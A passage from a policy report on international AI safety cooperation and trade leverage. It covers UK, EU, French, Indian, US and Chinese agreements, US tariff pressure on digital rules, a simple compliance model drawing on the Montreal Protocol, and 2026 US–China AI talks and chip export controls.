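The first two reasons are good reasons to refuse a clause on data flows, but much weaker reasons to refuse cooperation on safety. India could promise to name a contact point for AI incidents without giving away any data or limiting what AI laws it could pass. The third reason counts against a treaty that required India to license or restrict AI developers, but not against sharing test methods, which would help India judge whether its existing laws are enough.

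India's caution may also protect safety work in one respect. CSEP concludes that the EU agreement gives India only limited protection from standards set abroad, which it treats as a weakness. If India accepted strict limits on its regulators to please a larger partner, it would find it harder to act on a warning from AISI or anyone else.

### What France can offer

In February 2024 AISI and Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, announced a partnership on the safe and responsible development of AI. AISI is a testing body but Inria does research, so joint research was a more natural subject for the partnership than inspecting new models.

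Early in 2025 the French government gave AISI a closer counterpart by creating INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA brings together Inria, the national cybersecurity agency, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that studies digital platforms. Like AISI, it has no power to make a company hand over a model.

The partnership with Inria does not appear to have produced a joint evaluation by just the British and French bodies. The UK and France both took part in the international network's joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025, and India did not. France took part as a member of the network, so its bilateral arrangement with the UK may have made no difference. But the exercise is more hands-on testing than the UK is known to have done with India.

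The network published the exercise in July 2025, five months after the UK refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, which France hosted with India as co-chair. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The public disagreement was embarrassing for two close allies, but the technical staff continued their work.

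The same month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, came to London for a summit with Starmer. The most concrete AI result was a partnership between British and French supercomputing centres, including the one in Bristol that runs Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful AI computer at the time. As with the EU, the governments found it easier to agree on computing power than on testing.

A British and French initiative on a related subject has gone further. In February 2024 the two governments launched the Pall Mall Process, on the sale of commercial hacking tools and spyware, with a declaration. In April 2025, after more than a year of talks with other governments, companies and campaigners, the process produced a voluntary code of practice that more than twenty states supported at the start. Although the code is not binding, it shows that a declaration can lead to more specific commitments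 if the governments keep meeting and have one defined problem to work on. The UK and France have not yet chosen a comparable problem in AI safety.

### India and France together

India and France issued a joint declaration on AI in February 2025, after the Paris summit, and launched a roadmap for cooperation. They said their approaches to "safe, open, secure and trustworthy" AI were similar. The declaration has more safety language than most trade agreements, but the two countries did not say how they would find out whether a system was safe.

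A year later India hosted the next summit in the series. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the UK, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration is voluntary. Its main practical idea on safety is the Trusted AI Commons, an optional shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

Macron attended the summit and used the visit to upgrade relations with India. The two countries made 2026 a joint year of innovation and opened a centre for AI in health at a leading public hospital in Delhi. As in the UK's work with India, the visible result is a research centre that applies AI to a public service.

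### The arrangements side by side

| Instrument | Legal force | AI wording | Safety content | Body in charge | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–India trade agreement, digital chapter | Treaty in force; dispute settlement applies | Safe and responsible use of emerging technologies | Exchange of information; no model tests or AI incident reports | Joint Committee | None known |
| UK–India trade agreement, innovation chapter | Treaty in force; no dispute settlement | AI as a possible subject | Risk management, trials across borders | Innovation Working Group | First meeting due by July 2027 |
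| UK–India Technology Security Initiative, 2024 | Political | Responsible and trustworthy AI | Research; no joint testing programme | National security advisers | Joint AI centre announced |
| EU–India trade agreement, 2026 | Binding only after signature and ratification | None in CSEP's account | None in CSEP's account | Joint Committee | Data flows left to a review |
| EU–India Trade and Technology Council | Political | Trustworthy AI, language models | Exchange between AI Office and IndiaAI Mission | Ministers | No joint test known |
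| US–India TRUST initiative, 2025, and trade framework, 2026 | Political | Data centres and chips | Protection of the technology | The two governments | India joined Pax Silica |
| AISI–Inria partnership, 2024 | Agency arrangement | Safe and responsible development | Joint research | AISI and Inria | No joint evaluation by the two alone known |
| UK–France summit, 2025 | Declaration | Computing power for AI | Little | The two governments | Supercomputing partnership |
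| India–France declaration, 2025 | Declaration | Safe, open, secure and trustworthy AI | Shared principles | The two governments | Centre for AI in health |

The treaties add very little substance. The UK–India agreement is the only one of these instruments that is both binding and in force, and none of its provisions mentions frontier models, safety institutes or AI incidents. The political and agency arrangements contain little more, but two of them at least name the organisations that would cooperate.

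The UK–India agreement adds some permanence. The United States would have found it harder to change course between 2023 and 2025 if the promise on AI standards had been in a treaty. If the UK and India fell out over the carbon charge that Britain plans to put on some imports from 2027, India could not lawfully retaliate by cancelling the working group's yearly meeting, the way the United States paused its technology deal with the UK. But India could send junior officials with nothing to contribute, and the UK would have no remedy, because the chapter is outside dispute settlement.

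A treaty's permanence is also worth less when its text is so vague. Unless the UK and India use the review to write something better, they will still be promising in 2035 to try to develop frameworks, whatever has happened to AI by then.

The least obvious benefit is confidentiality. The UK–India agreement requires each government to protect information the other provides in confidence under the agreement, use it only for the purposes the provider specifies, and get consent before passing it to a third country. Disclosures required by domestic law are exempt. Memoranda between institutes usually contain similar promises, but they are not legally binding. If AISI shared a sensitive finding with its Indian counterpart through the working group, the treaty rule would probably protect it, and AISI could tell this to a developer worried about confidentiality.

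The two governments could therefore get more out of the agreement without amending it. At its first meeting, the Innovation Working Group could invite AISI and India's AI Safety Institute to propose a joint activity, such as testing how well a widely available model's safeguards work in Hindi and Tamil. The test would not require company secrets, and India has the Hindi and Tamil speakers that AISI lacks. France and the UK could arrange the same kind of test in French through AISI and INESIA without a treaty.

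## How the United States uses trade pressure on digital and AI rules

The United States has used trade leverage to influence technology policy more openly than any other government, but mostly to demand fewer rules, the opposite of what Trager and colleagues propose. Since February 2025 the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes, competition law and online content rules. Very little of this pressure has concerned frontier AI safety, but it gives some idea of how far tariffs can change another country's technology policy.

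### The American complaint

A digital services tax applies to the revenue a large technology company earns from users in a country. Governments introduced these taxes because a multinational can avoid a country's ordinary corporate tax by reporting its profits elsewhere. They usually set the thresholds so high that American companies pay most of the tax. The British tax, for example, applies only to groups with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces.

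The US government makes a similar complaint about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. By 2024 the European Commission had applied it to seven companies, six of which had American parent companies.

President Trump set out the American position in a memorandum of 21 February 2025, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (The White House, 2025). He complained that foreign digital rules burden American companies more than local ones, and that foreign officials openly admit designing taxes to "plunder" American firms. European politicians have sometimes helped his case. According to *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (Townhall, 2026), a partisan opinion article, France's Europe minister described the roughly $5 billion from a single Google fine as "a new revenue stream"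 for the EU budget.

The Commission replies that its technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", as quoted in TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. A neutral law can still fall mainly on American companies, so both sides have a point. The American case is stronger on tax than on competition, because a law about market power has to focus on the biggest companies, while a government could tax smaller ones too.

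### From the memorandum to the 100 per cent threat

The memorandum made it US policy to answer discriminatory or disproportionate foreign taxes, fines and rules with tariffs. Trump told the US Trade Representative (USTR) to decide whether to reopen investigations into the digital taxes of the UK, France, Austria, Italy, Spain and Turkey. He also told the Treasury to consider section 891 of the tax code, which lets a president double US taxes on the citizens and companies of a country that taxes Americans unfairly. The memorandum does not mention AI, but it covers any regulation that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, which could easily include an AI law.

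The threats broadened in August 2025, when Trump said he would impose tariffs on, and restrict chip exports to, countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory (Beecher Local, *Trump goes on attack over digital services taxes, threatens tariffs*, 2025). In November the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the EU to roll back its technology rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium (Washington Examiner, *Looking back on Trump’s crusade against tech regulations abroad*). The next month USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including Mistral, which it cited as a company that does business in America. Its complaint was about EU lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives in general.

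On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. He made the threat a day after EU countries had met his deadline for cutting their tariffs, according to Chiacu and Lawder's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on any country that imposes digital services tax* (2026). He said the tariff would override existing trade deals. That would include the EU's deal, which caps most American tariffs on European goods at 15 per cent, according to FBC News' *Trump plans new tariffs over EU digital services tax* (2026). TaxProf Blog's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariffs in Response to European DSTs* (2026) takes a sceptical view and suggests that the announcement was probably meant to attract attention.

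A month later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. On 24 July, Trump said he would immediately start a trade investigation into EU fines on American companies (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026)). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called some of the EU's demands "de facto forced technology transfer", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*.

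### What American law now allows

In 2025 Trump could carry out a tariff threat within days because he used an emergency powers law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law does not authorise tariffs. One reason, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations* (2026), was that Congress had not mentioned tariffs in it, although it had in other tariff laws.

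The government now relies mainly on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, under which USTR investigates a foreign practice and consults the foreign government. If USTR finds that the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and harms American commerce, it proposes a response, invites comments and normally holds a hearing before tariffs take effect. This takes months, but according to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*, the resulting tariffs are more likely to survive a court challenge.

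Trump therefore cannot impose a 100 per cent tariff through a social media post. The six European and neighbouring countries in the memorandum, including the UK, are more exposed than most, because USTR already found between 2019 and 2021 that their digital taxes discriminated against American companies. But the tariffs USTR planned in 2021 would have raised roughly as much as American companies paid in digital tax. A 100 per cent tariff on all British goods would be far larger, and harder to defend as a response to the tax.

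As of early December 2026, USTR does not appear to have opened the EU investigation that Trump announced in July. Politico reported on 22 November that USTR was preparing cases on digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia, according to SBS's Korean report *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. On 28 November, Townhall was still urging Trump to formally open the EU investigation.

Officially, the broad tariffs now in force or under discussion are based on issues other than digital rules. In July 2026 the United States imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies for failing to block goods made with forced labour, and these tariffs face a court challenge, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Prepares to Raise Tariffs on China and Other Countries*. On 25 November USTR proposed further tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, with a rate of up to 15 per cent for the EU.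 The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) gives 5 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. It also reports that the EU's rate could rise to 20 per cent if the United States judges that consultations have failed or that the EU has not kept its existing commitments. One of those commitments concerns digital barriers, so a dispute over digital rules could affect the rate even though the investigation was about manufacturing capacity.

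Brazil already faces a Section 301 action that covers digital trade. In November, USTR proposed adding a 10 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian aircraft, partly because it considers Brazil's digital reforms insufficient, according to Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026). The other grounds include payments, corruption, ethanol and deforestation, so it is unclear how much of the tariff is due to digital policy.

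### Promises in the tariff deals

The administration has also used tariff talks to obtain written promises. *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025), a report for the trade monitor Global Trade Alert, examined the deal texts available by December 2025. Seven deals contain a commitment on digital services taxes, usually not to impose any that discriminate against American companies. Ten support a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Five contain a general promise not to discriminate against American companies or digital products, but do not define discrimination.

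Governments have kept some freedom to interpret these promises. Malaysia's 6 per cent service tax on digital services raised about $387 million in 2024. Its trade ministry says the deal requires Malaysia only to apply the tax fairly, not to abolish it. Switzerland and Liechtenstein said only that they intended to continue without such taxes.

Cambodia and Malaysia have each promised to consult the United States before signing a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If the UK offered Malaysia a digital agreement with strong duties on testing American models, Malaysia might have to discuss it with Washington first. But the duty is only to consult, and it would not apply to a memorandum between safety institutes that was not a digital trade agreement.

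### What the pressure achieved

Giardini used Digital Policy Alert, a database that records government actions on the digital economy, to compare the eight months before the memorandum with the eight months after. The number of developments in direct taxation, the category that includes digital services taxes, fell by more than half. New restrictions on data flows fell by about a quarter, and binding measures fell more than guidance did.

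The database had 2,428 entries of all kinds for the earlier period and 2,328 for the later one, a drop of only 4 per cent, so slower record-keeping cannot explain the fall in tax measures. There was also reason to expect a rise. Many governments had held back their own taxes while they negotiated a common approach at the OECD, and they had more reason to act alone after Trump pulled the United States out of that agreement in January 2025.

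But the count does not show that the memorandum caused the fall, and Giardini explicitly avoids that conclusion. An entry can record a proposal as well as a law, so half as many entries does not mean half as many taxes. The two periods also cover different months of the year, and governments often announce taxes in annual budgets. A better test would compare countries that depend heavily on American customers with those that do not, over several years. If only the first group had pulled back from such taxes, American pressure would be the most likely explanation.

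Individual cases are better evidence of whether US pressure caused these changes, but the evidence is mixed. Canada dropped its 3 per cent tax in June 2025, hours before it was due to take effect, to continue trade talks with the United States. India abolished its 6 per cent levy on online advertising in April 2025, but it had already removed another digital levy in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Pakistan suspended a tax on foreign digital firms in July 2025, and France reportedly decided against an increase.

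The UK kept its tax and still obtained a tariff deal in May 2025. CCIA now describes the British tax as potentially the largest in the world by revenue. Canada sells about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States and the UK about a sixth, which probably explains much of the difference. The refusal has still hurt the UK somewhat, since the tax was among the American complaints behind the suspension of the technology memorandum.

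The pressure also did not end European interest in such taxes. PBS's *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026) reports that Trump made his 100 per cent threat because, he said, European countries were discussing new ones that were "imminent". EU members that have hesitated have often had their own reasons. Interfax's Russian report *Трамп поручил расследовать действия ЕС в отношении технологических компаний США* notes that Ireland has consistently opposed an EU-wide tax as harmful to its economy, and that Germany has long been cautious because Europe lacks alternatives to American services.

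The Commission also reportedly delayed several competition fines during the 2025 tariff talks. It then fined Google €2.95 billion, Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. US pressure seems to have affected the timing of the fines more than the decision to impose them.

### The EU and the United States, from a joint roadmap to a tariff deal

The EU and the United States used to discuss AI in a friendlier setting, the Trade and Technology Council. They created it in 2021, and ministers met there about twice a year. In December 2022 the council adopted a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. The roadmap had no legal force. Under it, experts were to agree on terms, cooperate on international standards, and find ways to measure and monitor AI risks.

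The work on AI terms made the most progress. The experts published definitions of 65 terms in May 2023 and a revised list in April 2024. At the Council's meeting that April, the two sides also announced a dialogue between the new EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. This could have led to shared test methods, but ministers never met in the Council again. That last meeting took place under President Biden, so Trump's tariff threats did not cause the break, but his administration did not revive the forum.

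ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, says the Council ended in failure "after reams of meetings". That judgment is fair if one expected the Council to settle disputes over digital regulation, but a little harsh on its AI work. That work took few resources and produced a usable glossary, although the two sides never announced a joint test of a model.

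In August 2025 the EU and the United States published a joint statement on their tariff deal. They promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not impose network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The main AI item was the EU's stated intention to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The EU also planned to adopt security rules like the American ones to keep the technology from leaking. Neither side promised to test models or exchange incident reports.

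American negotiators obtained wording on particular European laws. The statement offers some flexibility on the EU's deforestation law, its carbon border charge and two laws on companies' social and environmental duties. It does not name the DMA, the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online content) or the AI Act. The Commission said it had told the United States that changes to the DMA and the Digital Services Act "were not on the table", according to Newswav's *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*. The United States may have asked for changes to the AI Act and failed to get them, but the statement mentions no concession on that law, although it is quite open about the others.

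The digital promises have not ended the dispute. ITIF quotes Greer as saying in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". By July he was saying that real dialogue required a ceasefire. Townhall reports that a European Parliament committee has taken up draft changes to a telecoms law that could allow network usage fees after all. If the EU adopted the changes, the United States could reasonably accuse it of breaking a promise.

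### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

In November 2025, three months after the joint statement, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. This may have been partly a concession to Trump. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* mentions "considerable geopolitical pressure" in explaining the proposal, but also says that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards they needed did not yet exist.

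Late standards are the best-documented reason. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and ensure accuracy, but leaves much of the detail to European standards. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply. Without them, it would have to guess what regulators would accept. The European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) adds that member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

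European companies also wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause the month before. American companies lobbied too, and reports of "pushback" from technology firms do not always distinguish between European and American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups, found that 69 per cent of the Commission meetings they examined in 2025 were with business, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. That figure shows how much access business had to officials, but it does not show which argument persuaded them.

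The most useful test of US influence is which duties the EU postponed. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government had most to gain from a delay to the duties for general-purpose models. European companies had also asked to postpone those duties, but they took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission proposed giving the AI Office more responsibility for systems built on such models. The main delay applied to high-risk systems, which many European companies build or use and which still lacked standards.

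The politics inside the EU also fit this explanation. Parliament and the member states both supported postponement fairly early. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that their talks stalled in April 2026 over how the Act overlapped with rules for particular sectors. If the standards had been ready, the Commission would have found a delay much harder to justify. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to propose a delay, or a longer one, but there is no good evidence that the pressure was decisive.

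### How little has concerned frontier safety

The table separates the targets of American pressure.

| Target | Main American step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | Tariff threats; promises in seven deals | Canada dropped its tax; the UK kept its own |
| Competition in digital markets | Threat to investigate EU law and fines | The EU delayed some fines, then imposed them |
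| Online content | Review of EU and UK rules; visa restrictions on a Brazilian judge | Switzerland delayed a draft law, then published it |
| AI policy in general | Technology memoranda with the UK, Japan and South Korea | Shared support for "pro-innovation" policy |
| Rules for frontier models | Objections to the EU's code of practice | The EU published the code and applied the duties on time |

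The last row shows the clearest case of American pressure on a frontier safety rule. Bloomberg reported that in April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code that July with a chapter on safety and security, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. The letter may have influenced details of the final text. The letter was a diplomatic objection, and no tariff threat specifically about the code is known.

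The UK's promised AI law is a more worrying case. Labour's 2024 manifesto committed the party to binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Giardini notes that the government then delayed the bill, reportedly to align with the United States. The reports appeared in the same month as Trump's memorandum, so tariffs threatened under it can hardly have caused the delay. Ministers also wanted to attract investment and faced a separate argument over AI and copyright. If the reports are right, the UK gave up more frontier regulation to avoid displeasing the United States than the EU did after an open American complaint.

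The United States has also used technology memoranda to change the purpose of safety institutes. In its memorandum with Japan, the two governments write of "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute towards promoting AI innovation through a secure and trustworthy ecosystem. The memorandum with South Korea has the same verbs, but the one with Britain, signed a few weeks earlier, has only "advancing". All three provide for better understanding of advanced models, so the change need not stop safety testing. In the Japanese and South Korean texts, however, the governments seek that understanding partly "to drive continued AI adoption".

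American pressure on frontier AI rules may be rare mainly because few such rules exist abroad. CCIA's list of British measures that could provoke retaliation covers tax, competition, online safety and encryption. It contains no frontier safety law because the UK has none. The outcome of threats over tax is also a poor guide to what would happen if the UK passed such a law. A government can replace the revenue from an abandoned tax, but it may have no substitute for testing a dangerous model. But the US government might resist foreign access to America's most advanced models more strongly than it resists a 2 per cent tax.

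The Commission does not appear to have used its new power under the AI Act to fine developers of general-purpose models yet. A large fine on an American developer for poor safety testing would fit the memorandum's description of a foreign burden on an American company, and USTR could investigate it under Section 301, as it could a fine under the DMA.

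## Whether market access and chip exports can restrain frontier AI development

American tariff threats have changed some foreign technology policies, but a state that restrained its most advanced AI developers would give up far more than Canada did when it dropped its 3 per cent digital services tax. Whether a trade threat could secure such restraint depends on how much the state would lose by restraining its developers, how much trade it would lose by refusing, and how likely other governments are to detect and punish non-compliance.

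### When a trade threat changes a government's decision

These three quantities fit into a simple model. A state that weighs only costs and penalties will comply with a safety rule if

C < p × L

where C is the cost of complying, L is the trade loss it would suffer as punishment, and p is the chance that other governments discover a breach and punish it.

Suppose complying costs a state 20 units of national income and being punished would cost it 50. If the probability of punishment, p, is 0.3, the state breaks the rule, because it saves 20 and expects to lose 15. If p is 0.5, it expects to lose 25, so it complies. The decision changes at 0.4, which is 20 divided by 50.

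The chance of punishment, p, is the chance that others detect the breach multiplied by the chance that they then act. If inspectors would catch six breaches in ten and governments would act on half of those, p is 0.3. With the same inspectors, p would rise to 0.5 if governments acted on five out of six detected breaches.

Whether governments punish a breach depends on their own interests. Suppose that a government that cuts off trade loses 15 through higher prices and retaliation, and gains 8 in safety and reputation. After a breach, it would rather do nothing. The other state can foresee this, so p is close to zero however good the inspectors are. A threat is credible only if the punisher would prefer to carry it out, which is why the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues would penalise members that failed to punish others.

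L includes only trade that the state would keep by complying. If its partner will withhold chips whatever the state does, losing them gives the state no reason to comply. C can also exceed L. A government that expects AI to transform its economy or its army might put the cost of stopping at 200, and then even a guaranteed loss of 50 would not be enough. But C is lower for a government that fears its own companies' systems, because it would count some of the restraint as a benefit.

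### Why trade restrictions worked for the ozone layer

The best precedent for such a threat is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990, its members had to stop importing CFCs, the main such chemicals, from non-members, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting CFCs to them. Members also drew up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that they would not buy from non-members. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits.

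Every country in the world had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992 and is the usual example of a country that joined because of the protocol's trade restrictions. Members hardly ever had to use these restrictions.

The conditions were unusually good. Compliance was fairly cheap because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs and were already developing substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The US government had reason to act even without a threat, because it expected the health benefits to be worth much more than the cost. Countries outside the treaty stood to lose a lot of trade, since it could take effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Detecting violations was manageable because a laboratory can test a cylinder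 of gas.

The threat was also credible. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that members had their own reasons to exclude non-members' products. If members had let those products in, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, and the members' own companies would have lost business without any benefit to the ozone layer.

Members used money as well as threats. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the model, compliance costs a country 20. If a fund pays 12 of that, the chance of punishment needed to secure compliance falls from 0.4 to 0.16.

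The members also considered banning imports of goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. The broadest version of an AI import ban, which would cover products designed with the help of uncertified AI, would raise the same problem.

Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. No such measurement exists for AI, because a company can train a dangerous model without leaving a trace in the air that foreign scientists could detect.

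### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, and in 2026 the officials who ran the two countries' trade talks also discussed AI risks. These dealings are the closest real case to a bargain over trade and AI safety.

The US and Chinese governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to restart the talks and created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The two countries' teams discussed AI in September during trade and economic consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on the 21st. Days later Xi visited Washington, and both governments announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel.

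Both governments have confirmed these two decisions in similar terms, the US in a text carried in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in an announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China included AI in the same eight-point list as the tariff cuts.

What happened next is less certain. VOA (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Bessent discussed the incident mechanism in September with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's side in the trade talks, but that it was not yet working in mid-November. People familiar with the preparations said the two sides had until then relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

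Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). Trump said they both thought it good to have at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what those would be, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz). Bessent described their agreement on military AI more specifically, saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account that Rediff quotes mentions human control but not armed forces.

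| Subject | The US government | The Chinese government | Known only from press accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Confirmed, with the next exchange by November | Confirmed, with the next round in November | Details of the planned talks |
| Incident channel | Agreed to set it up | Agreed to set it up | Not working in mid-November |
| Safeguards for AI | Trump supported a minimum, undefined | Xi called for cooperation on safety risks | None |
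| Military AI | Bessent said humans must always be involved | Xi spoke of human control in general | None |

By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel had started operating or published the results of a November round of the dialogue. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

### Whether the trade talks carried the safety talks

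The trade talks provided the negotiators, meetings and timetable for the safety talks. Bessent and He could discuss an AI incident channel in September because they were already meeting about tariffs. Three summits in seven months also gave officials deadlines they might not have had if AI had been the only subject.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have made a trade benefit depend on AI safety. The trade commitments in the American text are much more concrete than those on AI. The Board of Trade had agreed on recommendations to ease tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China was to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. On AI, the two governments promised to exchange views and set up a channel for incidents. The published terms would not entitle the United States to cancel any tariff cuts if China never answered a message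 on that channel. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times. The incident channel was still not working at that point.

In the model, L is zero for the AI promises. China may still value the talks as part of a calmer relationship. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, suggests that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. That would give it a reason to cooperate on AI, but a general wish for good relations is a much weaker incentive than a penalty for a specific breach.

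The chip dispute offers some evidence that AI safety talks with China can survive new export controls. On 16 November the United States announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, yet Xi still raised AI safety with Trump three days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The dispute therefore did not have the effect that MacCarthy and Schonander fear when they advise keeping export controls out of safety talks. But China may have seen little point in cancelling talks that had required so little of it.

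China had more powerful ways to retaliate. It had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons, but the suspension was due to end in late November. The wider trade truce runs to 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses and the officials keep talking about AI, that will be good evidence that the safety talks can continue without it.

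According to the Brookings Institution (2026), its long-running unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University continued through periods of tension because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust". In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing official body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such bodies last if they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and are useful to both sides. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina also favours narrow cooperation, including technical exchanges on evaluation and joint exercises.

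The maritime precedent shows that a separate technical channel is still exposed to politics. In August 2022 China cancelled meetings under that agreement after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A separate channel is at least safe from routine trade disputes, like those over soybeans.

### What the chip rule of November 2026 controls

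Advanced chips are the strongest form of trade leverage in AI, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model and American companies design the best ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. But Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres, and the rule announced on 16 November is meant to stop this. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

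A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, computing power above a set limit to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts renting them to such a customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

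The limit still allows a fair amount of training. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and runs at 40 per cent of that, 750 of them would take about 39 days to complete 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would begin to require a licence for a model. The chips would take a little over a year to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. The rule is better suited to blocking the largest training runs, which use far more computation than either threshold.

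The rule is powerful, but its conditions do not depend on how safely a company works. A Chinese developer with excellent safety tests would still need its data centre to obtain a licence, whereas an American developer with no tests would not. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to stop certain foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US national security and foreign policy interests. The rule also formally removes the Biden administration's control on exports of model weights, which the Trump administration had said it would not enforce.

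Denying a rival computing power may help safety by slowing one side of a race. It could also make the race worse if the rival responds by building its own chips and hiding how many it has. China has invested heavily in domestic chips, and export controls have not stopped its companies from producing capable models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The controls could encourage Chinese safety measures only if the United States offered to relax them in return. In a Fox News interview, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer models had overtaken them, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That offer depends on the chips' age, so China would gain nothing by accepting inspections or limiting its developers.

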